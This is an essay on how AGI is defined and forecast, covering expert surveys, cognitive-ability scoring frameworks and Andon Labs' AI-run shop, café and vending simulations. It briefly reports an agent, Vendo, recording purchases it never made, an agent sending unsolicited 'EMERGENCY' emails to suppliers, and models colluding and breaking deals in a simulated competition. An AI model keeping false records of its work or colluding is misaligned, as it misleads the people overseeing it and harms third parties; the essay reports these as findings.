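A newer survey uses a more detailed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026 and defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system has to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The baseline is human performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as professionals improve with the help of AI.

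The median expert gave an 80% chance of reaching this before 2100 and, assuming that it happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a date of 2047. Both dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that included, the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 60% chance by 2065 (three quarters of 80%), so the year with an even chance is somewhere in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

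In most respects, this milestone is easier to reach than HLMI. It leaves out physical work, allows the AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and lets it cost more than a person. The panel also answered two and a half years later, after very fast progress. Yet its forecast is later than 2047, the date researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. The panel may be more cautious because it includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. The definition is also stricter in a few ways, since it requires a product on the market and sets a high standard for the human competitor.

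The institute asked panel members when more than half of them would *agree* that AGI exists. Someone could expect such a system in 2035 and still think that the panel will argue about it until 2045. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post about the same panel, pointed out an error involving this kind of question, and the institute corrected it. A footnote in the 2026 post mistakenly describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

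Users of Metaculus, a website that pools their predictions rather than surveying a panel, forecast when somebody will first announce a general AI system. The forecasting question defines such a system by tests rather than occupations. A single AI must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, average 90% on an exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, and score 90% on a set of programming problems. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median forecast moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

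These tests are much easier to judge than "every task", but a date for the whole bundle is the date when AI passes the last test, which could well be the model car. An AI that did all the world's office work but handled small plastic parts badly would fail, and an AI that passed every test might still be unable to hold down a job. The 22-year shift in the forecast therefore shows that Metaculus users became much more optimistic about these particular tests, but it doesn't directly show what they think about the automation of labour.

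### Putting the definition next to the date

A small change to a threshold can shift a forecast as much as a different kind of definition can. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks humans are paid to do. The median respondent thought that AI could already automate 21.5% of them. Respondents saw an even chance of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50. A forecast about "nearly all tasks" that gives no number could refer to either threshold, even though the two dates are 25 years apart.

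A precise definition of AGI matters more as the expected date gets closer. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast". An error of six years hardly matters to someone planning for 2116, but a government with three years to prepare for AGI should act very differently from one with nine.

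People who repeat a forecast tend to leave out the definition behind it. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. A reader of such articles would learn that AI researchers expected machines to overtake people by 2047, but probably not that the date for occupations was 2116.

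Adamczewski pools the two sets of answers into a single forecast to stop people choosing the number they like. The
pooled forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling makes sense if both groups were trying to date the same event. But if many of those who answered about occupations had adoption in mind, 2073 is an average of the dates of two different events and isn't a forecast of either. It seems better to report both dates, each with its definition, and to say that nobody knows why they differ.

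Forecasters can avoid much of this trouble by choosing an event narrow enough to describe in a sentence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) does this with a milestone called "Automated Coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. People can debate when that will happen without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

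A single narrow milestone leaves out a lot, so it also helps to forecast several, as Cotra does with six. A forecaster might give one date for AI that can do 90% of office tasks, another for AI that can do every job, and a third for when machines have actually taken over most of those jobs. Comparing the dates also exposes contradictions. Each person in the 2023 survey gave dates for either every task or every occupation, so nobody had to explain why the forecast for every occupation was 69 years later than the forecast for every task.

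## Human-level definitions: cognitive profiles and levels of AGI

Someone can count tasks or jobs without saying what intelligence is, but comparing an AI's mind with a person's requires at least deciding which abilities to compare. Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from psychology. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", published two years earlier, left the list open and dealt mainly with how good an AI has to be, and at how wide a range of tasks.

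### A theory of human intelligence

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after three psychologists, is based on about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test results rise and fall together. For example, if people with large vocabularies also tend to understand difficult passages, but neither result strongly predicts how well they can picture a rotated shape, psychologists would infer that the two language tests draw on one ability and the shape test on another.

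The theory arranges these abilities in three layers (Fourati, 2025, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*). Dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a detail, form the bottom layer. They group into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, which form the middle layer. The theory puts a single factor, *g* (general intelligence), at the top because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this scheme.

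Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped put the theory together, is one of Hendrycks's 32 co-authors. McGrew's list has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six of them, which cover smell, touch, bodily movement and specialist knowledge. They rearranged the rest slightly, treating the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as two abilities and combining two kinds of speed into one.

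### How the score adds up

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide among narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), 2 for working out what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. In the adaptation test, the AI has to sort cards by an unstated rule, using only feedback on whether each choice was right. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation, so it scored 7.

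| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

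The tasks for long-term memory storage would be easy for most people. They include repeating an address heard earlier in the day, describing the main conflict in a film from last weekend, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed that week. Both models scored zero because their training was over and they couldn't retain anything new between sessions. A model can draw on a great deal of text within a session, but Hendrycks and colleagues count that as working memory. They call using it in place of lasting memory another "contortion", which is expensive and fails when a job takes weeks.

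The total depends on how one divides the mind into abilities, much as the share of work that AI can do depends on how one divides up the work. If storage and retrieval counted as a single ability, as they do in McGrew's list of 16, GPT-5 would score 20% on it, and its average over nine abilities would be 61% instead of 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they accept that other weightings could be just as reasonable.

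The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This should help the definition outlast any particular benchmark, but it also means two graders can give the same model different scores.

In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, both old models by then. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd guesses that the later GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it had software that let it work as an agent, but he doubts it would reach 100%. In September 2026, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* compared GPT-6 Astra with a long list of proposed tests and found no direct results for the model on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence.

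One of the co-authors, Adam Khoja, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had increased his confidence in these dates. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) examine where GPT-5 lost points and what it would take to gain them. They think ordinary engineering will be enough for nearly all of them. For instance, on one test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8% fifteen months later, against a human average of 88.9%. They expect lasting memory to need a breakthrough, but only one about as big as the "reasoning" models of 2024.

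That is about twenty years earlier than the expert panel's median date for AI that outperforms professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Khoja is one forecaster, and probably a relatively optimistic one, but the two forecasts also concern different milestones. An AI could pass every one of these tests without anyone having shown that it can do an accountant's job.

### What an average hides

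Suppose two AI office assistants both score 90% overall. The first scores 90% on each of the ten abilities, while the second gets full marks on nine and zero on long-term memory storage. On Monday, a manager spends an hour explaining to both how the company handles refunds. By Tuesday, the first has forgotten a detail or two, but the second remembers none of it and will need the same hour of explanation every working day. The second may be better at mathematics, but most managers would keep the first.

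Fourati argues that the ordinary average is the wrong way to combine the scores, because it lets a strength make up for a missing ability. His alternative uses the generalised mean. Each of the *n* scores is raised to a power *p*, and the average of the results is then raised to the power 1/*p*:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the weakest scores pull the result down further. When *p* is 0, it is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the *n*th root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, and replaces any score of zero with a tiny positive number so the calculation still works. On this measure, GPT-5 falls from 58% (its total in an earlier version of the scores) to 24%, and GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%.

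The same method clearly separates the two assistants, but adding a third assistant with a little memory reveals an odd feature of the method.

| Assistant | Ordinary average | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every ability | 90% | 90% |
| 100% on nine, 0% on memory storage | 90% | about 38% |
| 100% on nine, 10% on memory storage | 91% | about 77% |

Getting a tenth of the memory tasks right doubles the score, although an assistant that forgets 90% of what it hears would still be frustrating to use. Fourati also supports the measure by noting that 24% is close to the 10% to 18% that GPT-5 scored on one of Chollet's reasoning tests. This is weak evidence, since there is no reason to expect percentages on two such different scales to agree.

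Hendrycks and colleagues' simpler solution is to publish the whole profile as well as the total. They also require a score of 100% for AGI, which a model can't reach if it lacks any ability, so the choice of average affects only claims about partial progress, such as "halfway to AGI". Khoja's 95% threshold is a little looser than this definition, because a model could pass it while failing almost half of the memory tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues more generally that an AI that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

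### Levels of AGI

In DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and found some too vague about tasks and others too vague about quality. In response, they proposed a grid with performance on one axis and generality on the other.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator | People doing small tasks through a website |
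| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

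A general system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, and so rated them "Emerging AGI". A revision from September 2025 still lists no examples of Competent AGI, the level that Morris and colleagues think best matches most earlier definitions. They place OpenAI's definition two levels higher, at Exceptional.

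The name "Emerging AGI" is confusing because it can mean either that AGI has arrived in a weak form or that it hasn't arrived yet. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the framework classed current systems as Competent narrow AI, without any level of genuine AGI. But the original framework describes chatbots as Competent only for a subset of tasks.

The grid is based on six principles for any definition of AGI. The definition should judge what a system can do, not how it does it, so it should not require consciousness or human-like thinking. It should cover both generality and performance. It should require cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks. A system should qualify if it can do the tasks, even if it has not been deployed. The test tasks should resemble things that people value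 in real life. The definition should also mark stages toward AGI as well as the endpoint.

Morris and colleagues don't require an AGI to perform physical tasks, but they allow that an AI might need a robotic body to learn some things about the world on the way to becoming one.

The principle about potential is hard to apply. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people, but say it might be only Competent in practice because most users don't know how to write good prompts. If the test should reflect real use, as their fifth principle suggests, it isn't obvious which rating is right. They deal with a related problem by grading autonomy separately, from AI as a tool to AI as a fully independent agent, so a very capable AGI could remain a tool if its owners wanted.

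Morris and colleagues proposed no test. They leave open which tasks to include and what share of them an AI must pass, although they expect this share to be very high and probably short of 100%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also offer five levels of generality, and *Defining AI Agents* reports their complaint that the original grid has only two, narrow and general. With only two levels, a system that can do forty kinds of task and one that can do four thousand must each be classed as either narrow or general.

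### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026 a DeepMind team that included Morris and Legg filled some of the grid's gaps with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which lists ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The team drew on neuroscience and other parts of cognitive science as well as intelligence testing, and argued that earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, miss parts of human cognition and lack a solid comparison with real people.

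To make that comparison, researchers would give the same tasks to an AI and to a large sample of adults with at least a secondary education, under the same conditions. They would keep the questions private, so that no model could have seen them in training, and have an outside party check the results. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people the AI beats, without combining these percentages into an overall score that could obscure a missing ability. An AI below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

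The paper's only cognitive profiles are of hypothetical systems. The team says there are few good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and DeepMind launched a public competition to build more.

Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, the DeepMind team would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how a product works inside and its parts may not be separable. The team concedes that, under this approach, better software around a model makes the model seem more intelligent, and that a memory test means little if the AI can look up the answer. To partly address these problems, the team would give the human participants the same tools.

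### Which humans?

The choice of comparison group can decide the result. Suppose an AI translates Portuguese contracts better than 30% of professional translators do. It would also do better than about 97% of all adults, because most adults know no Portuguese. Todd thinks only the first figure is interesting, since nobody hires a translator at random from the population. Morris and colleagues agree, and compare an AI on each task only with adults who have the relevant skill. The 2026 DeepMind framework uses a broad sample of adults, so its result would be closer to the second figure.

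Hardly any individual would qualify as Competent on the DeepMind grid, which compares an AI with skilled people at every task. A good translator is usually a poor chemist and has never drafted a will. The problem is milder for Hendrycks and colleagues, but they concede that a score of 100% requires mastering everything on their list, which is more than one can expect of the average graduate. In both cases, "human-level" refers to a composite person. This is probably the right standard for deciding whether AI can stand in for people in general, but it makes "as intelligent as a human" a misleading summary.

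A reader who commented on Todd's post objected to any comparison with humans. A mathematician can do far more with a pencil than without one, and far more again with mathematical software, so the human level depends on which tools and how much time the tester allows. The DeepMind rule about equal tools makes the comparison fair but doesn't specify which tools to allow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts the exactly specified comparison group as one strength of the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but notes that the definition doesn't state whether an AGI must act on its own initiative or need only answer when prompted.

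### Tests built for people

A vocabulary test covers only a few dozen words, but psychologists can draw conclusions from it about a person's knowledge of thousands of others because they have tested many people and know how the results correlate. Researchers cannot assume that the same correlations hold for an AI. A child who recites a poem she learned last weekend has shown that she can memorize poems, but a model that recites it may have seen it ten thousand times in training. Morris and colleagues raise this doubt and say that researchers must check whether psychological tests are suitable for computers before using them.

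A model's failure on a test can also be misleading. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which one completes a pattern of shapes. When the models got the same puzzles as written descriptions, the best scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. A low score on this test suggests weak reasoning in a person with normal eyesight, but the models' low scores seem to have been caused by poor vision.

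Hendrycks and colleagues reply that graders should reword the questions, or use similar but different ones, to catch a model that has trained on the test. They also treat passing a set of questions as necessary for having an ability, but usually not as sufficient. These precautions help with memorised answers but do less to address the deeper worry that an AI might pass every test for a skill such as planning and still plan badly in situations that psychologists never thought to test because no human who passed would have trouble with them.

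### No evidence of useful work

A high cognitive score also doesn't show that an AI can do everything an employer needs. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing on definitions, uses the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including projects that take months. None of the tests in the ten-part profile lasts that long. Todd suspects that even a score of 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities will be hard to benchmark.

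Hendrycks and colleagues don't dispute this. They write that their score is not "a direct predictor of automation" and leave economic measurement to others. The DeepMind team expects each of its ten faculties to matter for some kind of real work. For example, an AI that can't plan should struggle with long projects. But the team adds that researchers still have to demonstrate these links, and that anyone deploying an AI should test it on the actual job. On this view, a cognitive profile is most useful for diagnosis. If an AI bookkeeper keeps making mistakes in the third week of the month, a job test will reveal the mistakes, and a profile may show that the cause is poor memory rather than poor arithmetic.

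### Intelligence without a body

Functional definitions differ from these proposals over whether AGI depends only on the AI system itself or also on its physical means of acting. For Hendrycks and colleagues, and for Morris and colleagues, bodies, factories and deployment have no bearing on whether a system is generally intelligent. A physicist who loses the use of both hands is no less intelligent, and the same should go for an AI that has no robots. For Buterin and Cotra, the ability to do physical work matters too, because however intelligent the AI is, a power plant will stop if nothing can replace a worn bearing, and civilisation or the AI population will stop with it.

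Passing one kind of test doesn't guarantee passing the other. An AI could get full marks on all ten abilities in a world where people still do all the mining and build all the chips. It would be an AGI by the 2025 definition but would not survive long without those people. Conversely, a large population of specialised AIs and robots could keep its mines, chip factories and power plants running for a thousand years, yet have no sense of rhythm, be unable to judge a melody and know nothing about human popular culture. Cotra would call that population self-sufficient, but Hendrycks and colleagues would take points off for each of these gaps and might find that no single system in the population came close to 100%.

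## AI-run shops: from single tasks to a working business

Unlike a civilisation without people, a shop without a human manager can be tried out. A shop needs stock, staff, prices, permits and customers all at once, and it won't last long if any of these is missing. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test one task at a time, so they can't show whether an AI could manage all this. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real-world settings, has been putting agents in charge of small businesses to find out.

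The company started with a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office around June 2025. A year later, its co-founder Lukas Petersson said the machine had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and he doubted that humans could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). A similar machine at the offices of the Wall Street Journal went broke. According to Futurism, its AI started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The newspaper's reporters also talked it into giving away its stock.

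### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop called Andon Market in Cow Hollow, a well-off part of San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

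Luna did most of the setting up. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026) describes how Luna advertised on job sites and invited 20 people to phone interviews. It offered some of them a job after about three minutes and rejected others with very good CVs. The founders had thought that candidates who knew a lot about AI would be a good fit, but Luna turned them down because they lacked retail experience.

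People still do all the physical work. They stock the shelves and greet customers, who then have to tell Luna by telephone what they want to buy. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. Luna can ask a human "Board" for help when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy, according to Andon Market's blog post *On Running a Real Business*. Felix Carson, who works in the shop, told IEEE Spectrum that it is almost as if he were running the place himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes that remark, but also Carson's view that Luna is a "decent manager" who is flexible when people need time off.

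Luna does some things well. Local artists and traders negotiate directly with Luna over the terms for selling their work in the shop. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that one customer tried and failed to bargain down a $75 hoodie and to find out the shop's profit margins. This is a clear improvement on the machine that gave away its stock.

Many of Luna's mistakes involve things any manager would be expected to keep in mind. SFist (2026), a local news site, reported that Luna got the shop ready for opening day but did not schedule anyone to work. In *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, Schäfer describes a plan to have no price tags, so that customers would have to phone Luna about every item. The staff ignored it and put up prices. Luna also charged $48 for a book with a printed price of $25, and after months in business it still had no permit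 for the awning and shop sign. Carson thinks a human would have dealt with the permit long ago.

In August 2026 Luna dismissed an employee for the first time, after the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and kept issuing warnings and arranging extra training. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

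Luna can write a policy and can apply one when somebody points to it, but it didn't connect the two without help. Petersson's co-founder, Axel Backlund, made a similar point about the whole business when Leib interviewed them. He said Luna knows that a shop has to buy items, set reasonable prices and have people to run it, and "can do all of those tasks individually", but he suspects that making a profit takes something more strategic.

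### How much the shop has lost

Soon after the opening, Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By late April it had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth. The rent is about $7,500 a month.

The later figures in the press all seem to come from Andon Labs, which shows the shop's accounts on screens in the shop and on its website. A reporter from the news site SFGate visited in September and found that $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left. Schäfer cites slightly earlier or more exact figures from the German magazine Der Spiegel, which put the remaining money at just under $62,000, revenue at about $25,000 from 800 products, and the cost of the AI's computing at $26,000. The SFGate reporter wrote that revenue was far below the cost of the AI, but in Der Spiegel's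 figures the two are nearly equal.

The accounts can't be complete. If the shop has used up $38,000 of its original money and all $25,000 of its revenue, it has spent $63,000. If that includes the AI bill, $37,000 is left for everything else, and four months' rent would take $30,000 of it. The remaining $7,000 would have to cover stock, decoration and wages, but Luna had spent twice that on stock alone by April. So the accounts must leave out either the AI bill or some other large cost, and the shop has used up more than $38,000 of its original money.

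Rent is the cost most likely to be missing from the loss figure. A staff member told Axios that Anthropic and Andon Labs will cover rent and operations for three years. Adding four months' rent brings the loss to about $68,000, and wages may be missing too. But some of the money went on setup and on stock the shop can still sell, so later months could cost less.

### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Baristas do the physical work and get instructions through the messaging app Slack. The budget was $21,000, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on an Associated Press report. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. The café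 later passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities.

Mona was much worse at the daily running of the café. Some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first weeks. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept going off, it ordered 22.5 kg of tinned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put its oddest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves, on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

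Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona "completely forgets" having placed it. GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage had a similar cause. A café manager with no lasting memory could write an excellent napkin order every week and still end up with far too many napkins.

By mid-May the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, though Andon Labs hoped that most of this was setup costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café was still unprofitable and made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, Mona's computing cost at least as much as the café took in.

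### Why good task scores need not add up

Suppose a job has 100 steps and an AI does each of them correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing the whole job without one is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An AI that scores 99% on every step would therefore get something wrong in almost two jobs out of three. Now suppose that somebody catches and repairs nine errors in ten before they do any harm. Only one step in a thousand then goes wrong for good, and the chance of a clean job is

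0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

Good checking has the same effect here as making the AI ten times less likely to err, and it may be easier to arrange. But a shop keeps running past 100 steps, and after 1,000, the chance of having made no lasting error is back down to 37%, even with the repairs. Any business that runs for years will make mistakes, even one run by people, so it matters a lot how much harm each one does. Ordering too many gloves fills a shelf, but failing to schedule any staff keeps the shop from opening.

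The calculation assumes that the chance of failing at one step doesn't depend on what happened at the others. This is doubtful for an AI agent, because many of its errors may have the same cause. Without the assumption, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time at each step could complete anywhere from 0% to 99% of its jobs without an error. It would complete 99% if all its errors fell in one job out of a hundred, perhaps because it had misread the instructions for that job, and 0% if every job contained exactly one error, at a different step each time.

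When errors share a cause, a clean run can be more likely, but the errors are also harder to repair. If Mona has forgotten an order, having Mona check for duplicates from memory won't help. A checker with the same blind spots as the AI it checks might catch only one error in ten, which would raise the chance of a clean 100-step job from 37% to only 40%.

One error can also lead to others. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, which was supposed to buy supplies for the event. It lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made, so anything it later did based on those records was likely to be wrong too. It finally ordered everything the night before, and the supplies barely arrived in time. Petersson told the conference that Vendo is "really good" with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred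 in parallel.

In both shops, people caught many of the errors. The staff at Andon Market put up the prices, and the baristas stopped Mona from cooking the eggs. The Swedish police sent back Mona's first application for outdoor seating, which included a sketch of a street Mona had never seen. When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". Willison objects that this wastes the time of people who never agreed to take part in the experiment. The shops' results also overstate the AI's ability, since an agent without this free help would have done worse.

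### When one task is left

Even an AI that makes no mistakes can leave a business completely dependent on people. If one unit of a product requires 100 tasks, each a day's work for one person, then 100 workers can make one unit a day. If AI takes over 99 of the tasks, at no cost and in any quantity, all 100 workers can move to the last task and raise output to 100 units a day, but the business would still produce nothing without them.

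| Tasks automated | Daily output with 100 workers | Daily output with no workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 2 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 99 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | As much as the machines can make | The same |

An economist who looked only at output would see a great success at 99 tasks, and it would probably count as one under a task-based definition of AGI too. Under a functional definition, the AI gets no credit until the last row, because every earlier row still needs people.

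Economists have studied this kind of dependence for decades. Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies together the quality of every task to find how much of a product's full value remains. A product that takes 100 tasks, each done at 99% quality, keeps only 37% of its value. Good work on the rest of the shuttle couldn't make up for the seal, and it increased the loss when the seal failed.

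More recently, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have applied a related idea, "weak links", to AI and economic growth. In their model, doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another. Even when fast-improving machines do most tasks, the tasks left to people hold back output.

How far these arguments apply depends on whether the remaining tasks are indispensable. Businesses can often avoid a task by changing how they operate. A vending machine, for instance, is a shop redesigned to need no shop assistant. Petersson finds that AI does better the simpler the operation is, and jokes that nobody at Andon Labs has found a coffee maker with an API, a software connection that would let an agent operate it. With a suitable machine, a café could make at least some of its drinks without a barista.

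The hundredfold rise is also a best case, because most of the workers can't move to the last task if it is surgery, and customers may not want a hundred times as much of the product. Neither limit changes the result when there are no workers. If Carson and his colleagues left Andon Market, nobody would unpack the deliveries, however well Luna had negotiated them.

### Other explanations for the losses

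Many shops with human managers also lose money. Andon Labs has no second shop with the same lease and budget and a human in charge, so nobody knows how much of the loss is due to Luna. Demand may simply be too low. When Carson spoke to IEEE Spectrum about an hour into a shift, two customers had come in and neither had bought anything. The SFGate reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon, even though the shop is in a good location for passing trade.

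However, working out what people nearby would buy is the manager's job. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) argues that the shop has no clear purpose and that most of its revenue will probably come from tourists curious about AI. If so, the novelty is keeping sales up, and an ordinary shop with the same stock would do even worse.

The shop may also be worth more to Andon Labs as publicity than as a business. The founders never expected it to make much money, and an employee told Axios that they were not "pushing sales". If its backers are paying the rent, it can lose money for three years without closing. Newspapers on two continents have written about it, so even a loss of $68,000 would be cheap advertising for the company, which in September opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that lets other people hand their businesses over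 to AI agents.

Luna's blog post responds to the charge that the shop is a stunt by citing the dozens of decisions Luna makes every day, most of them without human input. Petersson told Leib that the aim is to show what AI can do now and to measure how it fails. The shop can be both a real experiment and an advertisement. The interest in publicity is a good reason not to read much into the exact size of the loss, but a weaker reason to doubt that the mistakes happened. Funny mistakes do attract reporters, but a company that offers AI managers to other businesses would not obviously gain from inventing one that forgets its own rules.

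Luna's model also puts the shop at a disadvantage. Anthropic had announced Claude Opus 4.6, from its more powerful line of models, two months before the shop opened, and it has released much stronger models since. A shop run by Claude Fable 5.2 today might avoid many of Luna's errors, especially those caused by poor memory. We therefore can't infer how well the best current models would do from the losses of one older model in a particular setup.

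### Newer models on Vending-Bench

Andon Labs can compare models more fairly in simulation, where they all start from the same position. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version of Andon Labs' test. An agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It has to order stock, set prices, negotiate with suppliers (some of them hostile), and handle failed deliveries and refund requests. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. The test involves no real physical work, so it measures whether an agent can manage a business for a long time without losing track of what it is doing.

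In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on this test, and Futurism contrasted its performance with that of the failed machine at the Wall Street Journal. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, though this figure comes from a calculation rather than from a person playing. Epoch AI notes that even the top models make only a small fraction of that amount.

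Andon Labs has also run a version in which several models compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 came first in August with an average balance of $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. This isn't directly comparable with the $63,000, because the three machines competed for customers on the same street. Newer models have since come out, so $11,182 is probably a low estimate of what AI can do now.

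These results are hard to reconcile with Petersson's remark that humans could hardly do better than AI at running a vending machine. He was describing a machine in an AI company's office, where the customers are friendly and there may not be much more money to make. The simulation has hostile suppliers, and Andon Labs itself estimates that the models could earn much more there than they do.

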